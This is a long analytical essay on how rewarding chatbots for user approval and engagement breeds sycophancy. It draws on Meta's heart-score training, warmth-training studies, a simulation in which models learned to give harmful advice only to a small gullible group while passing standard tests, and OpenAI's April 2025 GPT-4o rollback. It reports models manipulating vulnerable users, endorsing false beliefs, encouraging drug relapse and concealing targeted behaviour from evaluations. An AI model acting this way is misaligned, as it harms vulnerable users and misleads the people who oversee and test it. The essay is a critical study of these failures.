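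Fewer questions and more goodbyes should make conversations shorter, whereas a company that rewarded long conversations would push its chatbot towards questions and unfinished business. Ratings and conversation length can therefore reward opposite behaviour, even though both are measures of whether users like the product. Meta did not publish conversation lengths or return rates for the three versions, but Han and colleagues note that the hacking may trade long-term engagement for short-term approval. That would be odd, because they chose the signal partly because it correlated with retention. For the user with the resignation email, ratings favour a warm send-off and conversation length favours keeping them talking, but neither measure depends on whether they send the email.

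To remedy the goodbyes, Han and colleagues propose counting the heart score only when a reply is already helpful enough. That would exclude pointless farewells but might still let validation through. Both of the invented replies about the resignation scored at least 0.5 for helpfulness, so a threshold at that level would admit both, and the heart score would then favour the cheering one.

### Training for warmth directly

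Meta's experiment doesn't show whether a warmer chatbot also makes more mistakes or accepts more false beliefs. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this without user ratings. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, ranging from a Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

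The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was higher by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases of 8.6 points for medicine and 4.9 for general knowledge. The researchers' summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models and conditions. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task, so even the average increase is substantial.

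Ibrahim and colleagues then added a personal remark to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points, the largest for any remark they tried. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. In a separate test, users stated a wrong answer they believed, and the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the study's example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry and agrees that the Earth is flat.

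Several checks suggest that the warm models largely kept their general abilities. Four of the five did about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge, and all five kept their scores in mathematics and still refused harmful requests. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, which suggests that warmth, rather than the extra training itself, caused the warm models' additional errors. However, the warm rewriting deliberately added "validating language" along with empathy and informality. That language may account for some of the models' readiness to agree, and a style that was only friendly might do less harm.

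*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes the explanation that warmth made the models less reliable. It responds to the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, which appeared in *Nature* under a less blunt title. The main experiment adds a control that the Oxford team had not used, training models on the original ChatGPT replies without changing their tone. On three of the same question sets, three small models lost about 6 points of accuracy on average, whether the replies were warm or unaltered. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between long chat conversations and short factual questions.

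This is a serious objection, but it doesn't explain why cold training on the same kind of data did so little harm. Shi and colleagues trained models with about 8 billion parameters on almost ten times as many conversations. The cold models had at least 32 billion parameters. Both results could be right if heavy training on unsuitable data hurts small models whatever the tone, and warmth causes additional errors in larger ones.

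Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also count against warmth. Their second experiment used training data that better matched the tests. It compared models trained to always be warm with models trained to vary their tone, for example by being firm with users who were wrong. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the always-warm models scored 7 to 29 points lower than the others and also did worse than before training. But adding emotional remarks to the prompts improved honesty on this test in all six models examined, including the warm ones. The extra harm that Ibrahim and colleagues found with sad users may therefore depend on the kind of question.

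Meta found that rewarding hearts makes a chatbot's tone warmer, and the Oxford team found that training for warmth can make a model more willing to accept a false belief. It is therefore plausible that rewarding hearts makes chatbots endorse what distressed users believe, but the two findings may not combine this way. Meta kept a large weight on helpfulness, which may have discouraged factual errors, whereas the Oxford team trained its warm models only to imitate rewritten replies. Exclamation marks and good wishes are also different from validating language, and Chi and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can make a chatbot warm without making it endorse much of what users believe.

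A preliminary experiment by Shi and colleagues comes closest to connecting the two. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, mainly on a score for empathy, with additional terms for length and quality. Its empathy improved, but its factual recall and honesty declined, and it agreed with users slightly more often. The reward came from an automatic scorer, not from users, and one run on one small model is weak evidence. A stronger test would give Meta's three versions the questions that Ibrahim and colleagues asked, including those from users who are sad and mistaken.

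## How training can single out a small vulnerable group

Meta measured the effects of training on hearts across all its users together, but a language model can treat users differently. It bases each reply on the whole prompt, which includes the conversation so far and, in many products, notes from earlier chats with the user. If those notes show which users like validation, training on user feedback can teach the model to validate those users and stay candid with everyone else.

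### Why 2% of users can be enough

Suppose that 98% of users give a thumbs up only to candid replies, and 2% only to validating ones. A model that is always candid gets an approval rate of 0.98, and one that always validates gets 0.02. A model that validates the 2% and is candid with everyone else gets 1.00.

The gain over always being candid is only two percentage points. A large A/B test could detect it, but the gain would look like a general improvement and give the company a reason to release the new version.

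Training can pick up this small gain because the model learns from individual conversations. Within the 2%, switching from candour to validation turns every thumbs down into a thumbs up. Training therefore pushes the model towards validation when the notes describe someone like these users, and towards candour when they describe someone like the other 98%. If the model had no information about its users, the majority's ratings would outweigh the minority's and everyone would get candid replies.

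The model also has to tell the groups apart quite reliably. Let h be the share of the small group that it validates, and f the share of everyone else that it validates by mistake:

approval = 0.98 × (1 − f) + 0.02 × h

This exceeds 0.98 only if h is more than 49 times as large as f. To meet that condition, a model that validates half of the small group must make the same mistake with less than about 1% of other users.

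A model trained on paid annotators' ratings has much less opportunity to learn to single out a small vulnerable group. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only the tactics that work on annotators in general.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues were apparently the first to demonstrate this kind of targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeated the following steps:

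1. The model talks to simulated users.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.

The researchers call users gameable if a model can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. In the first experiments, every user was gameable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations across four settings. The table gives the average user rating for each setting before and after training.

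| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful impulse, such as gambling or returning to drugs | Encourage the impulse | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking help | Hearing nothing about a booking error that the user can't see | Claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
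| Advice on a risky action | The conversation after taking the risk and enjoying it | Play down the dangers, so that more users take the risk | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | Agree even with extreme views | 6.76 | 9.62 |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This is somewhat surprising, because the method can only reinforce replies the model produces, and the original model rarely produced harmful ones outside the advice setting.

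Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to relapse, so the researchers next mixed two kinds of user in that setting. Each had a memory entry with a name, job, history and character traits. The traits suggested that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model that played the user had matching instructions. In conversations about overspending, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision, and the others wanted it to tell them not to overspend.

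Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with the rest. In one comparison, a restaurant owner says he has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and wants to control his anger. When the notes on him describe him as open to feedback, the model suggests exploring the causes of his stress. When they describe him as believing the chatbot is infallible, the model blames his staff and family and tells him to yell at them more often.

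The average ratings show how hard this would be to notice.

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained only with gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The model trained only with gameable users became much worse for everyone else, which a company would notice immediately. The model trained on the mixture got better ratings from both groups. Its average rating, with gameable users weighted at 2% and other users at 98%, rose from 6.74 to 7.13. Gameable users account for only about 0.04 of that rise, so most of it was real progress with ordinary users. Gameable users' ratings rose only about half as much as when all users were gameable, so the harmful replies were probably milder or less consistent.

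### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two published sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. The first sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one. The second measures whether its feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work. The toxicity test measures how often the model's sentence completions are offensive.

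Higher scores are worse on all three tests. The original model scored 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10, so it looked marginally safer. None of the test questions included notes describing a gullible user, and without such notes the model behaved normally.

The tests also measured the wrong things. Even the model trained only with gameable users scored just 0.21, 0.31 and 0.18, although it encouraged drug use and theft. A model can answer quiz questions accurately and write politely while still telling someone with an addiction that a relapse is a good idea.

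The researchers compare the targeting to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. Usually an attacker plants the backdoor, but here ordinary training on ratings produced it. They asked a related model, trained with 10% gameable users, whether someone who had never tried methamphetamine should use it. The model advised strongly against it. When they added two lines saying that the user depended on the chatbot and took its words as absolute truth, the model recommended the drug.

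A developer could look for such behaviour by having another language model judge conversations like those used in training. This worked in the therapy and political settings, where the harm was obvious, but worked less well where the chatbot nudged people more subtly. Outside testers usually can't use this method because they don't have the training conversations.

Newer tests include some of the missing context. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots with long-term memory, includes questions based on a user's profile that contain false facts or exaggerated value claims and invite the model to agree. It also tests whether a model confirms memories that aren't in its records. Such a test is more likely to expose targeting than a quiz from an anonymous user, especially if testers ask the model the same question with different profiles.

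### What the models wrote about their reasons

The researchers also asked the model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done during training. One invented user, Pedro, has been off methamphetamine for three days and wants a small dose to stay awake at work. When his notes contained gameable traits, the model wrote that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and planned not to mention the harms. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it planned to remind him of the dangers of relapse.

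Each therapy conversation in training lasted for a single reply, and the only reward was that reply's rating, so nothing rewarded return visits. In its remark about keeping Pedro in therapy, which sounds like a company's retention target, the model was probably producing a plausible reason for behaviour it had learned some other way.

In most of its written reasoning, the model presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do. In the most extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. Only one of 20 replies advised him not to take it. In rare cases the model wrote openly about exploiting the user's vulnerabilities.

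This evidence is hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answer. They also had to use what they call a "very extreme" prompt, which repeatedly asked for the motive behind each motive, because the reasoning was otherwise shallow and vague. That prompt may have produced some of the more sinister statements. Still, a developer who scans a model's reasoning for admissions of manipulation could easily miss this behaviour, since the model usually claims to be helping.

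### How much the simulation can show

The most obvious objection is that the researchers built the result into the experiment. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll confirmed that the team decided which users were gameable and marked them through character traits. The team's instructions also fixed what each user would reward. The experiment therefore can't show whether real users' notes would identify those who reward harmful validation.

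Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and users who take a harmful risk consistently enjoy it. They reply that they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They argue that the result matters if even a small share of real users give this kind of feedback. This seems right within those limits, and one change in the paper's wording reflects it. The preprint states that training "will learn" to target a 2% minority, while the conference version has "can learn".

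Real preferences are also weaker than the simulated ones. In the experiments on agreeing and challenging replies, people preferred agreement by a moderate margin, and many preferred something else. If the 2% approved of 60% of validating replies and 50% of candid ones, targeting them would add 0.002 to overall approval, a tenth of the gain in the first example. A reward for safety or helpfulness could fairly easily cancel out such a weak preference. The simulated training had no such reward, although the researchers found that adding safety data or filtering out harmful conversations only partly solved the problem.

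The simulated user also rated every reply, whereas Meta's users rarely left a heart, so there was much more feedback than in a real product. Even so, a group making up 2% of users and reacting as often as everyone else would have supplied about 2,000 of the 100,000 hearts in Meta's dataset. That may well be enough for a model to learn from if the group is easy to recognise.

Reviewers of the paper worried that the word "gullible" gave the answer away. In response, the researchers ran four more versions of the therapy setting, this time with 50% gameable users:

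- **Favourite colour.** The notes linked gameable users to red and the others to blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the gullible traits.
- **Clear differences in the first message.** There were no notes, but the two groups wrote noticeably different openings. The model again learned faster.
- **Subtle differences in the first message.** The model struggled to distinguish the groups after one message and did better after two.
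- **Identical first messages.** The model could learn who was gameable only from the user's next message. It behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

The colour result is a good answer to the reviewers. A model evidently doesn't need a concept of vulnerability to target vulnerable people, since any trait that correlates with their ratings is enough. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed the learning by making a safety-trained model more careful.

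The result for identical messages is weaker support for the claim about 2%. With rates of 75% and 20%, targeting earns more approval than constant candour only if gameable users make up more than about 21% of the population. At 2%, a model with these rates would earn more approval by being candid with everyone. Training with a rarer group would probably make the model more selective, as the researchers imply when they note that the rates should depend on how common gameable users are. But they tested subtle cues only with a common group, and the cues were obvious whenever the group was rare. Real vulnerable users are likely to be both rare and hard to identify.

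The team also repeated the training with three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour increased in all of them, so the effect is probably not specific to Llama. However, the published Gemma results cover the general increase across the four settings, not the targeting of a 2% minority. All of these models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might be better at recognising gameable users, or its safety training might be harder to undo.

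As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human judgments taught models to persuade people that wrong answers were correct. The study supports the idea that models can learn to win approval by misleading people, but it doesn't test whether they learn to single out vulnerable users, because those models were learning to mislead evaluators in general.

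### Memory and personalisation in newer models

A later paper, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), found that memory profiles of users were associated with more agreement, even in models that had already had preference training. However, profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was poor at building them, and information about the user had no such effect on GPT-5.1. The paper suggests that models often personalise replies by mirroring the user, which can turn into sycophancy.

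A model may reply more warmly to a familiar user without endorsing more of that user's beliefs. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared personalised and ordinary replies from nine models. When people asked whether they had been in the wrong in a dispute, seven of the models used significantly more validating language in their personalised replies, but personalisation did not systematically change how they assigned blame. When people made open-ended requests for advice, personalised replies were less likely to accept their framing of the problem. The simulated therapist, by contrast, supported the harmful plan itself.

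These studies don't show that training on user feedback caused the differences. A model could mirror people because it learned to from ordinary text, or because it was instructed to use the profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) helps narrow this down by posing the same question with no description of the user, with the matching description, and with the description of a very different person. If both descriptions make the model more agreeable, the cause is probably the presence of a profile, but if only the matching one does, the model is responding to who the user is. Running this comparison before and after training on ratings would show whether the training had strengthened the effect.

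Han and colleagues trained on reactions from real people, but their combined figures cannot show whether a small group was treated differently. The misplaced goodbyes were easier to find because they turned up in ordinary conversations. If a chatbot treated only 2% of users differently, someone reading 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none from those users.

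## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

In the simulations, standard tests did not detect the harmful replies because only a few users received them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered almost everyone, and the company's tests did not detect that either. Four days later, OpenAI was withdrawing the model. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two explanations and employees later described the decisions to reporters.

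### From release to rollback

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The company expected users to find the change fairly subtle. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Complaints began right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who jokingly asked the chatbot whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. According to a Verge story copied on techyes, the chatbot told a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" that this was incredibly powerful. OpenAI later wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Those faults matter much more than unearned compliments for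 the user who wants to resign by email before morning.

On Sunday 27 April Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. The edit was quick because it needed no retraining, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later noted that such edits affect replies less than post-training changes do. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

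### What OpenAI says went wrong

OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's second explanation, on 2 May, was much more specific. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies.

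In this account, the changes made the model flattering only in combination. OpenAI often tests small changes to training separately and then merges them into one model, and each of these had looked beneficial alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a candid reply 10 points above a flattering one. The thumbs reward then adds 6 points to the flattering reply, and memory and fresher data add 3 points each. Any one change leaves the candid reply ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 2 points.

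OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and didn't explain how fresher data would make a model more sycophantic. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could test the account directly with an ablation, retraining the model without one of the changes and measuring the difference. Comparing even a few of the eight possible combinations of the three changes would show whether the thumbs reward alone could produce the sycophancy. Neither explanation includes such results, nor does the August system card that discusses the episode, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any since.

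Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined the update's components and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. This supports the company's account, but it comes from the same company and also lacks figures.

User preferences had been shaping GPT-4o well before April. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe a method OpenAI staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on signals distilled from their choices. Before GPT-4o's first release, versions trained heavily on these signals did little better than others on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website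 where visitors pick the answer they prefer from two models. Schechner and colleagues also report that some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

The reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably not the only source of the problem. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used these ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for years. But even if the reward was new, OpenAI added it to a model that had already learned from users' preferences, so removing the April changes would not make the model neutral.

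### How the update passed its launch checks

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidates for the April update, each trained slightly differently. They chose the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, then tested those on some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one candidate, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

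The table gives the main checks as OpenAI described them on 2 May, with the New York Times reporting added.

| Check | What it examined | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Replies to fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on suicide or health | Among the best candidates |
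| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it | "Slightly off", according to some |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it and returned more often |

None of the offline evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had already published rules discouraging it, and its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work hadn't become part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have built one earlier. Because HH flattered people in general, even a crude test might well have detected the problem.

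The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered requests for help with something dangerous. Like Meta's safety model, they would probably have passed a reply that praised a hasty resignation. OpenAI was also developing tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

A deeper flaw in the A/B test was that OpenAI judged HH by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had partly trained the model on. If users overrate flattery, that error affects both steps, and a model that has learned to flatter will do especially well in the test. Picking the most popular of several candidate models then favors flattery further, much as best-of-N sampling does with single replies. An A/B test can still show that a model is slow, rude or broken, but it is a poor way to find out whether people like something that is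 bad for them.

Accounts differ on what the human testers noticed. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the concern never became a formal finding, but OpenAI describes a vaguer warning than these employees remember.

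OpenAI launched HH because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision was harder at the time than it looks now. A few testers were uncomfortable with the model, but it scored well on every formal check. Staff probably feel uneasy about many models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI hasn't said how often this happens, so it's difficult to judge how much weight the testers' discomfort deserved.

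### Why the test users and the public disagreed

Users also exposed the fault. OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The most vocal users hated the model, although A/B testers had liked it. If OpenAI had ignored its users altogether, it might have left HH in place for longer.

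The size of the audience may explain part of the difference. OpenAI hasn't published how many people took part in the A/B test, but if 100,000 did and one in 1,000 disliked the model enough to complain in public, those 100 people would barely change the average rating. Among 500 million weekly users, the same share would be 500,000 people, enough to make their complaints prominent on social media for a weekend.

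People in the test also had little chance to compare the replies they received. Someone told that their business idea has potential may believe it until they see a screenshot of the chatbot being just as encouraging about soggy cereal. A thumbs up rates one reply, but much of the trouble with HH became obvious only across many replies to different people.

The people who complained were probably not typical users. According to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished in February 2026, users on X and Reddit began baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers. One asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and the chatbot replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. Questions like this bring out sycophancy much faster than a request to shorten an email. OpenAI's expert testers also probed the model's manner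 instead of just using it.

Many people turned against the model within two days, which doesn't fit well with OpenAI's first explanation. If the main problem was that ratings capture short-term reactions, one would expect people to tire of the model over several weeks. It may have mattered more that they could describe in words what was wrong with the model as a whole, which they can't do with a thumbs down on a single reply.

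But a public outcry is an unreliable safeguard for vulnerable users. Most of the people who complained had seen through the flattery, and not everyone does. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, weeks before HH, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who were amazed by their conversations with ChatGPT. These people felt it understood them better than any person ever had, and thought it was revealing deep truths about the cosmos. Company leaders saw that this needed looking into, but a simple count of positive and negative feedback would have included these messages as praise.

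### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback brought back a version from late March that employees called GG. GG was also sycophantic, and Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered it as well as HH. OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

GG, the version restored by the rollback, drew no comparable protest, although it was again the default for hundreds of millions of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. They report that ChatGPT agreed uncritically with some users throughout the spring and summer. HH, the withdrawn update, was available to everyone for less than a week, so it can probably account for only a few of these cases.

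A list of cases can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI and others consider it unsettled whether chatbots cause such illness, while some doctors think agreeable replies can trigger or worsen it in vulnerable people. Even so, the rollback was only a partial remedy, because it replaced flattery that annoyed the public with a degree of flattery that most people tolerated, and nothing suggests that this degree was safe for someone with delusions.

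### GPT-5 and the protest that brought GPT-4o back

In April OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. In its May explanation it promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a new version first. According to Schechner and colleagues, the company says it adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence in later models.

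Fortune (2025) reported at the time that experts saw no easy fix, because companies would have to substantially change how they develop and train models to fully address sycophancy. OpenAI changed the training for GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025. The company took conversations representative of ordinary use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used that score as a reward. OpenAI reports offline sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

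These are large improvements, and the second result comes from real conversations. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same scoring method for training and testing. If it did, the tests share a weakness with the A/B test of HH, since a model can learn to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that the scorer detects.

OpenAI also kept using user preferences in other parts of the product. GPT-5 came with a router that chooses which model answers a message, and OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as which replies people prefer and when they switch models.

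OpenAI had described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable", and many users found it cold. They also objected to losing GPT-4o overnight, and Platformer attributes the backlash partly to that. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. One user told him that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o were a measure of its success. Those bonds could also be a sign of dependence, and the protest doesn't show which interpretation is right. It also doesn't show that people wanted bad advice, since some may have liked the old model's tone or built their routines around it.

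On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 after working with more than 170 mental health experts, which it says reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. But later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a target for daily use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by late November customers could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly".

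Giving people this choice is a reasonable answer to the complaint about tone. It does less to protect users whose judgment is impaired, because they may choose the friendly version for the same reason they would give it a thumbs up. How much this matters depends on whether the friendly version is only warmer or is also more likely to endorse what the user believes.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, that newer models offered what GPT-4o's fans had asked for, and that their feedback had "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI, some business customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and developers could still use it through its programming interface. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o,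 some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people using that interface to make their own replacements.

The 0.1% figure understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because by then the model was available only to those who paid at least $20 a month and selected it in a submenu for every new chat. That share was still roughly 100,000 people by Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate, and the Wall Street Journal said it could be several hundred thousand.

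OpenAI's announcement that it was removing access to GPT-4o did not mention safety. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that, in internal meetings, officials had said they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer models. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. Silberling (2026) notes in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model. The model had remained on sale for more than nine months after the rollback.

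More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April 2025, and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Accounts like his should be treated as carefully as those in the lawsuits. Together, they make it plausible that the model helped some people in crisis and harmed others, but they don't show how many people were in each group, or whether a less sycophantic model would have helped Estrella just as well.

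### Later models and later tests

On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that the subpoena demanded records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively" and already had protections in place. Such records could include the unpublished A/B test figures for HH and the unpublished ablations, if OpenAI ever ran them.

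OpenAI's published tests have changed considerably since HH. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, reports on long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated users are adversarial and react to what the model writes, so these tests can catch problems that build up over many messages. OpenAI had no such launch test in April 2025. The card lists no separate test for sycophancy, though. The company may run one without publishing it, but outsiders can't use the card to check whether the improvement reported for GPT-5 has lasted. A low score for emotional reliance would not rule out sycophancy, because a reply can discourage dependence on the chatbot and still accept a doubtful story about a user's manager.

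The August card also reports conflicting results from simulated and online tests. In the self-harm simulations, 9.9% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying users, broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 3.3% for its predecessor. The difference was statistically significant, but OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases for the test, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. When OpenAI tried the model online, it saw no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate the discrepancy.

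This decision was better founded than the one on HH, because the online test measured undesirable replies as well as user satisfaction. Still, an online test can easily miss a problem that affects few people. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. In a test group of 100,000 people, that would be about 70.

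## Training companion chatbots for longer conversations and return visits

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Their makers have more reason than OpenAI to train for usage, because people come for the conversation itself and rarely have a task to finish. Chai Research and Meta, which both run such chatbots, have published detailed accounts of how they train them to keep people talking and coming back.

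### Turning retention into labels

A company can't easily train a chatbot on whether people return. Chai Research, whose app has millions of daily users, calls retention its "north star metric" and defines it as the share of new users who send a message 30 days after joining. To measure retention for one version of the chatbot, the company has to keep thousands of people on that version for a month, even if it turns out to be bad. This produces a single figure, which doesn't show which replies brought people back.

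In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how Chai got around this. They used mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session, as a proxy for retention, which they could compare between versions after about 12 hours. They labeled each chatbot reply by what the user did next. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back and bad if the conversation ended. In another, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.

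Users produce such labels without trying, so there are plenty of them. Chai served over 70 million replies a day, which yielded about 6 million conversation endings and 14 million requests for a new reply, but only 700,000 star ratings.

The team then trained a small reward model to predict the label. An open model with 6 billion parameters, further trained on novels, wrote four replies, and the app sent the user the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. This method leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, although Chai planned to train it on the scores later.

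Labels based on whether the user keeps chatting can penalise good advice to a user in distress. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a user who wants to resign to leave the email until morning, and the user goes to sleep. The reply is labelled bad because it ended the conversation. Asking what else the manager said would have been labelled good if the user had responded with six more angry messages. Many conversations end for unrelated reasons, such as a bus arriving, but over millions of examples these affect all kinds of reply about equally. Advice to stop for the night probably ends conversations more often than other replies do, so the reward model would learn to score it lower.

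These labels can favour anything that keeps people typing, including quarrels and cliffhangers as well as validation. The link to validation is more direct when the label is a request for a new reply. Users may request one because the first reply makes no sense, but also because it raises an unwelcome question, such as how they will pay the rent.

### Longer conversations and more return visits

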